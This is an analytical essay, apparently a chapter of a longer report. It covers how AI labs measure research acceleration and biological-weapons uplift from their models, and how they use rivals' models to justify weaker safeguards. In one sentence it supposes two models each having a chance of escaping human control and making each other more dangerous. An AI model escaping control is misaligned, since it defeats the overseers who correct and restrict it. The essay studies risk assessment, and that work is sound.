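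Two readers of OpenAI's November data concluded that research was speeding up less than other measures implied. One of them, the forum user Grendel1209 (2026), noted in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that code per person had risen about eightfold, similar to the rise at Anthropic, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. He argued that if AI had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should show a large acceleration too, since its models were not far behind. This is an informal reading of a few graphs, and better experiments could make up for the slow growth in their number. But it fits Greenblatt's formula, in which a shortage of computing power limits what faster researchers can achieve.

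In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the length of the tasks that agents handled inside laboratories with outside estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores. For tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. Developers can produce exaggerated estimates, but those with good data can also correct them.

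In August, OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run its Astra model, for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power they devoted to training experiments with models of that class fell by 59%, but experiments with other models expanded enough to offset about 85% of the drop. An estimate that assumed all the work on Astra would stop without the model would therefore have greatly overstated the net drop in computing use. However, OpenAI measured computing power rather than discoveries, and the replacement experiments may have been less useful.

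### Looking for acceleration in the models

A laboratory can also check whether its models are improving faster, instead of asking how researchers work. Anthropic keeps an index of its models' overall capability, and a steeper rise in it would be a sign of acceleration. In February, Anthropic's best estimate was that progress had been fairly steady for about a year, though it had low confidence in this.

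The index and Anthropic's other tests sometimes give different results. The August report described an unreleased model, "Model 2", that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Thezvi notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, equivalent to about a month of normal progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. The substitution result may be more relevant to a threshold about automated research, but the policy defines acceleration by overall capabilities.

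A one-time jump in the score, perhaps from a much larger model, can also look like an acceleration even if progress then continues at the old rate. Another forum user, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's index in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the points fitted a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before, which would be a substantial acceleration but less than a doubling. The graph has so few models that including slightly different ones could change the slope, and METR had not been allowed to publish most of the underlying data.

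Even a clear acceleration would not show what caused it. Anthropic argued in the Mythos Preview system card that if AI had sped up the model's development, the cause was the earlier models its researchers had been using, not Mythos Preview itself. Greenblatt thought this reasoning was backwards, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger model would probably cause a larger one.

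In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had dominated recent growth in capabilities and that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models had typically been too high. This suggests that research may account for more than the two-thirds of progress that Greenblatt assumed. If it accounted for 90%, a fourfold acceleration of labour would make AI progress about 2.03 times as fast instead of 1.75, just enough to double it.

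Kaplan also wrote that computing power was still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If so, the exponent on labour may be lower than 0.55. If research accounts for 90% of progress and the exponent is 0.3, the same acceleration of labour would make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic could narrow this range using its records of what it spent on experiments and what it learned from them, which outsiders don't have.

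Forecasters already rely on such estimates. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. All of the update's forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the earliest of their forecasts gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

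## AI laboratories estimating whether their models help people make biological weapons

AI laboratories estimate whether their models would help someone make a biological weapon by giving people safer tasks that resemble parts of the work, then comparing those who have the model with those who don't. Anthropic can watch its own researchers at work, but nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people make a real weapon, and biological attacks are too rare to compare their number before and after a model's release.

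AI laboratories have a financial incentive to find that their models have little impact on weapons-making, because a laboratory that finds a large impact has to build safeguards, which take months to develop and sometimes block legitimate biologists. In most of the earlier cases, the incentive is to find a large impact. A forest project, for example, earns more if it claims one.

### How an uplift trial works

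Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups. One group can use the model and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. Both groups get the same tasks and the same amount of time. Some trials use written tasks, such as answering questions or drafting a plan, and others use practical laboratory work with safer materials. Graders mark the results without knowing which group each person was in.

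People given the model often get a version without its normal safeguards, because the laboratory wants to know what the model could contribute if someone bypassed them. The laboratory should decide in advance how large an effect would call for stronger protection. Otherwise it could see the result and set the threshold just above it.

There are two ways to express the result:

ratio = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

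difference = success rate with the model − success rate without it

If a model raises the success rate from 2% to 4%, the ratio is 2 and the difference is 2 percentage points. If it raises the rate from 30% to 60%, the ratio is still 2 but the difference is 30 points. Anthropic has often reported ratios, although the difference determines how many more people would succeed.

### Small trials at OpenAI and Anthropic

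In January 2024, OpenAI published an early trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Compared with people who had only the internet, experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and students scored 0.25 points higher. For completeness, experts gained 0.82 points and students 0.41. These differences were not statistically significant. If experts did benefit more than students, a trial that recruits only beginners could miss the people whom AI helps most.

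In 2025 Anthropic tested whether Claude helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon, using participants hired through two contractors. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute, which campaigns on AI risks, listed no such trial at six other companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, although OpenAI and Meta had tested earlier models this way.

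With groups this small, the ratio is very uncertain. Suppose each group has nine people. The internet group averages 25 points out of 100 and the model group averages 60, so the ratio is 2.4. If individual scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 20, each average has a standard error of about 6.7 (20 ÷ √9). The relative error of the ratio is then roughly:

√((6.7 ÷ 60)² + (6.7 ÷ 25)²) ≈ 0.29

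The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.4 to 4.2, so the model might have raised scores by only about 40% or more than quadrupled them. Most of the uncertainty comes from the internet group, because its average is low and a small error in it changes the ratio a lot. Even with 36 people in each group, the interval would run from about 1.8 to 3.2.

The highest ratio a model can reach also depends on the baseline. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that Anthropic set its threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times an internet-only score of 25%, or 125%. If scores could not exceed 100%, no model could have crossed the threshold, however useful it was. Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the threshold was reachable.

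Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards, including measures to stop it from helping with certain weapons-related tasks, although it had not established that the model crossed the threshold requiring them. Anthropic later said it took this precaution because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education make biological weapons.

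Whether a laboratory adds safeguards can depend more on where it places the burden of proof than on the data. Suppose its threshold is a ratio of 3 and its trial gives the interval in the example, 1.4 to 4.2. The laboratory must add safeguards if its rule requires them unless the trial rules out a ratio of 3, but not if its rule requires them only when the trial establishes a ratio of at least 3. Anthropic followed the first rule for Opus 4, so a weak trial led to more protection rather than less.

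### Anthropic's judgements about its 2026 models

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

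Students are poor stand-ins for such a team, so Anthropic also tested biologists with doctorates on written tasks. In a trial of Opus 4.5 in late 2025, those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial of the stronger Mythos Preview, the group with the model averaged 0.64 and the internet group 0.37, a ratio of about 1.7. The lower ratio doesn't mean that the newer model helped less, because the tasks and graders may have differed, and when the internet group scores 0.37 out of a possible 1, the ratio can't exceed 2.7. No plan in the 2026 trial was fully viable.

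In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, jc-aiwiki's summary of the model's system card, reports that teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 outperformed teams of specialists in one tabletop study. The study was only a paper exercise, but it tested something close to the criterion for the higher threshold.

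According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to make biological weapons. The company applied the safeguards for the lower threshold without settling the question.

Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Opus 5 in July, and in September it treated Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. It considered the uplift from the less capable Sonnet 5 limited, with some uncertainty. It was firmer about Mythos 5.1, judging that the model had actually reached the lower threshold, but again held its overall judgement "with some uncertainty".

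*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that the judgement about novel weapons depended heavily on exercises that people have to run. It called for larger exercises and third-party involvement. Automated tests are quicker to repeat, but the latest one the reviewers knew of for this threshold was one Anthropic had introduced in May.

Anthropic had also changed the higher threshold that month, saying the revision would "better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). The threshold previously covered models that could significantly help attackers develop novel weapons, and it now covers models that can substitute for scarce specialists. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Opus 4.8* that this made the threshold strictly harder to cross. For example, a model that halved a competent team's work without replacing a specialist could have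 met the threshold before May but would not meet it now.

### Asking participants what they could have done without the model

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger whom the previous section called thezvi, quotes results from an exercise with two scenarios and 16 participants in each. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submitted reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Opus 5.5. Thirteen participants in one scenario and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

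Both figures are guesses about a counterfactual. METR's first trial gives a reason to distrust the participants' guesses in particular, because its programmers thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. The graders had less reason to overstate the tool's help, but they had not watched anyone do the work without it.

The rise from 8.4 days to 15 is also hard to interpret. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the newer figure seems to imply a speed-up of about 7.5 times. But a report can take longer to reproduce because it is longer or broader, and the time saved can then exaggerate the benefit, as with METR's Cadillac tasks. A plan that would fail can also take three weeks to reproduce, and no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

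Anthropic's graders also found that the model persistently cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. These errors support Anthropic's conclusion better than the time estimates do, because they involve the kind of judgement a specialist would supply.

Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had probably not crossed the threshold, but asked what result would have shown that it had. He doubted that the method would catch a sudden improvement in advance. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, so it makes these judgements without the predetermined cutoff that a good trial would have.

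### Beginners in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory, which tested whether AI helps beginners with practical work. The trial followed 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five tasks, three of which formed the core of the procedure. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and had to work out which materials they needed.

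Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their safety filters. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Two couriers who took no part in the analysis collected the samples and mixed those from both groups together before anyone assessed them. When the researchers relaxed the standard for one task after the trial, they did not yet know who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen the new standard to favour either.

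| Share completing all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The ratio of success with AI to success without it was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If two more people with AI had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The interval includes the ratio implied by the forecast, 2.25 (27 ÷ 12), so the trial did not rule out a doubling.

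The forecasters expected AI to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points. By a rough calculation from the trial's counts, the true difference was probably between −9 and +6 points. AI may have helped in relative terms, but it almost certainly helped fewer additional beginners succeed than the forecasters expected.

Some other results suggest that AI helped a little. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, participants with AI were more likely to have reached the step. On one of the core tasks, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than the main comparison because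 it was designed after the results were known, but the interval makes a large average effect on such tasks unlikely.

Over the eight weeks, participants with access to AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The control group would therefore have estimated a larger effect than the people using AI.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and was one of two funders with a representative on its advisory board. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers registered the trial before participants started work. They registered their statistical analysis plan later, but before they knew who had been in which group.

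### Larger effects on written tasks

Written tests have produced much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of questions and computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They had results from experts without AI for four of the tests, and beginners with AI outscored those experts on three.

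The 4.16 is an odds ratio, so reading it as "4.16 times as accurate" overstates the improvement. People with only the internet were right about 5% of the time, so their odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying this by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, which correspond to an accuracy of about 18%. AI therefore made people about 3.6 times as accurate, which is still a large improvement, although they were wrong more than four times out of five.

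The design was also weaker than in Hong's trial. Ten people without scientific backgrounds did most of the written tasks, alternating between having AI and not having it in a fixed order rather than a random one. This let the researchers compare each person's work with and without AI, but ten people can't represent beginners in general. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the computer-based problems.

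AI did not help on one set of problems, for which the researchers had given both groups the scientific paper that explained the method. People with only the internet averaged 0.58, compared with 0.53 for those with AI. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI normally helps by finding and explaining such a source. If so, AI may have much less counterfactual impact on someone who already has the right paper or an experienced colleague.

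Several differences could explain why AI helped so much less in the laboratory. A beginner can copy a correct written answer without understanding it, but needs practice to carry out a procedure by hand. The models also gave Hong's participants wrong information for one of the core tasks, and beginners often can't tell when an answer is wrong. Both groups in that trial named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Wrong answers from the model also sometimes delayed participants in a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. The pilot compared only ten people and found no significant effect, though the results slightly favoured AI.

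A difficult step can also make it hard to detect a real effect on the other steps. Suppose a procedure has five steps, and AI raises the chance of success on four of them from 70% to 90% but doesn't help with the fifth, on which only 10% of people succeed. The share who complete the whole procedure rises from 2.4% (0.7⁴ × 0.1) to 6.6% (0.9⁴ × 0.1). This is a 2.7-fold increase, but in two groups of 77 people it would mean about two successes against five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If a later model also helped with the fifth step, many more people would complete the procedure.

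### How well the results apply to newer models

The models in both studies date from 2025, and laboratories have released much stronger ones since. A METR researcher who helped run Hong's trial counted four major releases during its eight weeks. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and it cost $1.9 million. A laboratory usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, so the best evidence will nearly always concern an older model than the one being released.

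The METR researcher proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests predict real performance. In the meantime, a company could release a model and tighten its safeguards later if a trial found a problem. That would not work for a model that anyone can download, because the company can't take it back.

People may also learn to use AI better even if the model doesn't change. In Zhang's study, the models alone often did better than beginners using them. On one test, the models scored 0.49 alone, while beginners using them scored 0.25. In Hong's trial, four in ten participants with AI never showed it a picture of their work. However, the heaviest users succeeded no more often than the rest on the task the researchers could analyse, so more use alone might not have helped.

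Uplift researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues raised this problem too. One, who worked at an AI company, thought that a complete novice might gain little from AI today but succeed after six months of practice. Another complained that people confuse how much a model helps its users now with how much it would help them after several years of learning to use it. A trial measures the first, but a laboratory deciding whether to release a model also needs to know the second.

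Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals. Attackers might be more determined and have more time, in which case a trial would underestimate the risk. A trial could also overestimate the risk. Hong's participants received a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker might struggle to obtain, and they did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route to a weapon doesn't rule out uplift on the others.

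These interviews are more useful for identifying problems than for estimating how common they are. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people and interviewed 16, only one of whom worked at an AI company. Two members of Hong's team also helped write the interview study, so it isn't a fully independent source of criticism. The studies discussed in the interviews ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and seven of the 16 examined worst-case misuse.

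Expert teams are the hardest to study. The METR researcher notes that they are difficult to recruit and that success is harder to define when the task is to invent something new. The expert trials described above all used written tasks rather than laboratory work. The strongest laboratory evidence is therefore about beginners, while Anthropic is least certain about well-funded teams trying to develop novel weapons.

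### Why Anthropic's baseline is a world with only 2023 models

A control group that uses the internet without AI is also becoming less realistic, as the internet people actually use increasingly includes AI. Hong and colleagues had to block AI summaries in search engines as well as chatbots, and four of the 76 people in their internet group still admitted to occasionally using AI to study. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions.

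If researchers let the control group use the ordinary internet, its scores will rise as the AI in search engines improves. Measured uplift could then shrink while the danger grows. One of Paskov's interviewees compared this to a frog in slowly heating water. Suppose 2% of people succeed at a task without AI, and each new model multiplies the success rate by 1.5. No model looks alarming compared with the one before it, but after four models about 10% of people succeed, about five times as many as without AI.

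Anthropic's policy uses a fixed baseline for its higher weapons threshold. The threshold covers models that allow a team to do something that would "otherwise" require a leading specialist, and a footnote gives a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". Under this baseline, a new model can't appear harmless just because last year's model was almost as capable. The lower threshold has no such footnote, so its baseline is unclear.

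OpenAI's 2024 trial tested GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, and found only small and statistically insignificant gains over using the internet alone. This is a little evidence that the fixed baseline, the world of 2023, was close to a world without AI for this purpose, although a trial of that size could have missed a modest effect.

Researchers could keep 2023 models running and give them to a control group, but they cannot recruit people who have never used anything newer. As time passes, the comparison will depend more on someone's judgement of what a team could have done in 2023. The same model can also look much less important when it is compared with what rival laboratories already offer rather than with a fixed 2023 baseline.

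### Are the laboratories too cautious, or are the tests too weak?

Anthropic's record can be read as evidence that laboratories err towards caution. The company added safeguards to Opus 4 before it knew whether they were necessary. Hong's trial of Opus 4 and other models then found that they helped much less than experts had forecast. According to METR, the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat.

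*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the number of biology requests blocked by Fable 5 by about 85% in August 2026, because the safeguards were stopping too many harmless ones. The company continued to block requests in areas such as virology and toxicology. The original safeguards were evidently too broad, but this does not mean that Anthropic had overestimated how much the model could help an attacker.

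The experts' forecasts also do not show that the laboratories themselves overestimated uplift. The forecasters were subject experts and people with a good record of prediction, and they were wrong about the difficulty of the work as well as about AI. They expected 12% of people with only the internet to succeed, but about half that share did.

Ho and Berg's review of eight laboratories supports the view that companies choose tests that can't settle whether their models help people make biological weapons. In June 2025 they found that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had apparently published nothing about testing for biological risks. Question-and-answer tests that a computer can mark made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

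If a model does badly on these biology tests, it probably won't help an attacker much, but a good score doesn't show how much of that ability would carry over to laboratory work, as Hong's trial later confirmed. By 2025 models were already doing well on most of these tests, so the results no longer provided much reassurance.

Ho and Berg also argue that laboratories have an incentive to test or report too little, since a worrying result leads to delays and extra work. A drug company usually has to show that its product works, so a small, noisy trial counts against it. The same trial would favor an AI laboratory that wants to show that its model does not help attackers, because small trials rarely find a significant effect. Poorly trained participants and a short time limit would also favor the laboratory.

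In their review, Ho and Berg found that Anthropic had published more evaluations than any other laboratory, with ten for Opus 4 compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They considered Anthropic's decision to add safeguards largely justified. The evidence did not establish that the model could help an amateur make a weapon, but it made this plausible. A laboratory can therefore act cautiously on tests too weak to support a precise estimate.

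Anthropic has been more cautious about its threshold for known weapons than about its threshold for novel ones. It added safeguards for known weapons because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. Yet it has repeatedly concluded that its models fall short of the higher threshold, for novel weapons, while admitting that it is unsure. Under the rule it used for Opus 4, the "much less clear judgment" about Mythos 5 might have been enough to treat that model as having reached the higher threshold.

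In practice the gap is smaller than this suggests. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic introduced protections against both kinds of weapon with Mythos 5, even though it judged the model to have crossed only the lower threshold. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the newest model. The public gets it with strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for a less restricted version. The proposed intermediate levels would leave less to the company's discretion by tying extra protection to evidence that a model has removed one obstacle to making a weapon, even if others remain.

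## AI laboratories measuring their risk against what rivals would do anyway

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a fixed baseline, a world with only the AI models of 2023. A laboratory can also compare its model with what rivals offer today. If a rival's model would help an attacker just as much, the laboratory can argue that releasing its own model, or weakening its safeguards, adds almost no danger. This added danger is called marginal risk, and it can be close to zero even when the absolute risk, measured without a baseline, is high.

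A laboratory can't honestly argue that its rivals would create the same risk anyway unless it knows a lot about those companies, which keep secrets from it. It also has a financial reason to conclude that the risk is small, as it does with its weapons tests.

### What the companies' policies allow

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counted 13 organisations that had published a safety framework, which is a policy for handling severe risks from their models. At least six referred to rivals' models, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

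In April 2025, OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its *Preparedness Framework*. The section allows OpenAI to lower its own safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share evidence that they are stronger.

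The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's should stop two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, but it still allows a large drop. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 9 out of 10 and the rival's rated 2, OpenAI could lower its own to 3, provided it judged that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. In May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to severe risks, and in August it announced plans to revise the framework.

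Under Meta's original framework, from February 2025, a model reached the "critical" threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. OpenAI's clause can loosen safeguards that a model already needs, whereas under Meta's test a model with an equally capable rival might never have needed them. In April 2026, Meta replaced this framework with what Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls a "significantly updated and more rigorous version".

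Google DeepMind applied the argument mainly to protecting models from theft. Its September 2025 framework allowed weaker security for a model whose capabilities were not "meaningfully different" from those of publicly available models with weaker security. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model. The next version, in April 2026, raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The company still holds that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by the policy tracker ConductAtlas.

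Anthropic's position has changed the most. In 2023 it allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Even then, it would have consulted governments first. In October 2024 it widened this exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

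Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* how version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy reversed its approach in February 2026. Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals did not match them. It now promises more modest ones, and will adopt stronger ones if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. It did not weaken any safeguards already in place, but it dropped the implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.

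The current version, 3.4, ties several promises to competitors. One is the promise to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead. If there is strong evidence that all rivals with highly capable models have contained the catastrophic risk, Anthropic also promises to match or exceed their overall precautions, and to delay development until it can. If a single rival adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it but won't necessarily delay.

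A laboratory is most likely to argue that its own model adds little risk when a rival has an equally capable model with weak safeguards, and none of these promises covers that case. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

The promises to delay also depend on clear or strong evidence about rivals. Anthropic expects to lack this evidence in many cases, and without it the company has no obligation to delay. By contrast, it added safeguards when it was unsure about its own model, Claude Opus 4.

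### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic says it made the change because the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one developer paused to improve safety while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The one that paused would also no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic writes that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

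This argument can be strong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a careful laboratory and a careless one are equally likely to be the first to build a dangerous model, and the chance of a catastrophe is 2% if the careful one is first and 10% if the careless one is. The overall risk is then 6%. If the careful laboratory drops out, the risk rises to 10%, even though that laboratory is no longer building dangerous models.

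Some precautions are also beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. A promise to meet such a standard or pause can also encourage a company to deceive itself. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause, so the company had a reason not to do so. Williams and Freund were unhappy at first that Anthropic had dropped the commitment to pause, but concluded that it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise the company would not follow.

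Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, adds that a company at the frontier can raise other companies' safety standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Almost every time, he writes, those companies then took more interest in the practice. He argues that Anthropic could in this way make AI less dangerous than it would be without the company. This is a developer's estimate of its own counterfactual impact, and it is very difficult to check.

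Employees below the top level of these companies also believe competition makes it hard to slow down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI development.

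The argument's weak point is that it treats rivals' behaviour as fixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's racing leads others to race too, and Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field. Suppose competition from the careful laboratory leaves both companies less time for safety, raising their chances of catastrophe from 2% and 10% to 6% and 16%. The overall risk with both in the race is then 11%, slightly higher than if the careful laboratory had stayed out. A laboratory with good intentions could therefore change the baseline against which it is measured, as the factories that produced extra waste gas to earn carbon credits did for profit.

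### What a laboratory would have to know

According to Williams and colleagues, a laboratory claiming that lower safeguards would do no harm has to judge what the rival's model can do, judge how well the rival has protected it, and show that total risk would not meaningfully rise.

To judge a rival model's capability, a laboratory needs results from the same tests it gives its own model, ideally with the safeguards removed. Normally only the rival can run those tests, and its public statements may exaggerate what the model can do or cite tests that aren't comparable. Companies have occasionally evaluated each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. But even full access may not be enough to determine what a model can do, as Anthropic found with its own Opus 4.

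The rival's safeguards are even harder to see. An outsider can ask the model dangerous questions and count the refusals, but if the model answers, the outsider can't tell whether the company would notice and close the account. Companies keep some protections secret for competitive or security reasons, and two companies can achieve similar protection with different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that laboratories seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to measure a rival's reliably.

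Errors at these two steps will tend to favour weaker safeguards, even if the laboratory is honest, because it may lower its own protections if it underestimates a rival's but leaves its own unchanged if it overestimates them. Because of the optimizer's curse, a laboratory that looks at several rivals and responds to the one that seems most careless will often pick one whose safeguards it has underrated.

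Even a laboratory that assessed its rival perfectly would not know whether total risk would stay the same. For deliberate misuse, it would stay the same only if attackers knew that the rival's model could help them, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using both models together. An attacker may use the most famous model even if a more obscure one is more dangerous. No laboratory has this information about attackers, though each can see how its own customers behave, and intelligence agencies may know something about likely attackers.

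The harm from accidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful medical advice, depends partly on how many people use the system. Suppose a careless company has 10 million users and its model seriously harms one in 100,000 of them, or 100 people. A larger company has 40 million users and harms one in a million, or 40 people. If the larger company copies its rival's standards, it will harm 400 people, and the total will rise from 140 to 500. Each company knows how many users it has, so this number is one of the easier parts of the estimate to check.

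The risk of losing control adds up in a similar way. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%. Williams and colleagues also warn that several escaped models might make each other more dangerous.

The conclusion depends on all three judgements being right. If a laboratory has an independent 80% chance of being right about each, it has about a 51% chance of being right about all of them (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The companies' frameworks don't explain how they would make any of these judgements.

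Other industries rarely use comparisons with competitors to justify weaker safety measures. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. Under the AI companies' clauses, the weakest rival can become a reason to lower standards. European transport regulation also uses a relative standard, but it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so the best existing systems set the minimum.

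### How small shares can hide a large total

Marginal risk can also mislead when everyone's facts are right. Suppose developers A and B have models that would help attackers equally, and attackers need only one of the models.

| Models released | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0% |
| A only | 5% |
| B only | 5% |
| Both | 5% |

With both models available, A can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own would leave the risk at 5%, so its marginal risk is 5% − 5% = 0. B can claim the same, yet together they caused the entire 5%. The call centre in the section on layoffs had a milder version of this problem, because the separate effects of its software and its lost contract did not add up to the number of people who left.

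Meta's original test would have failed here, because neither model uniquely enables the catastrophe. If A released first, its marginal risk at that moment would be 5%, but it could deny blame by arguing that B was about to release anyway. Anthropic's 2024 exception allowed this kind of reasoning, because it covered rivals that were "on track to imminently pass" a threshold. Two developers with such a clause could each cite the other's plans and weaken their safeguards before either had released anything.

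Courts have faced the same problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every mine liable. A regulator could likewise ask what would have happened if no developer had released such a model, instead of asking about each developer separately.

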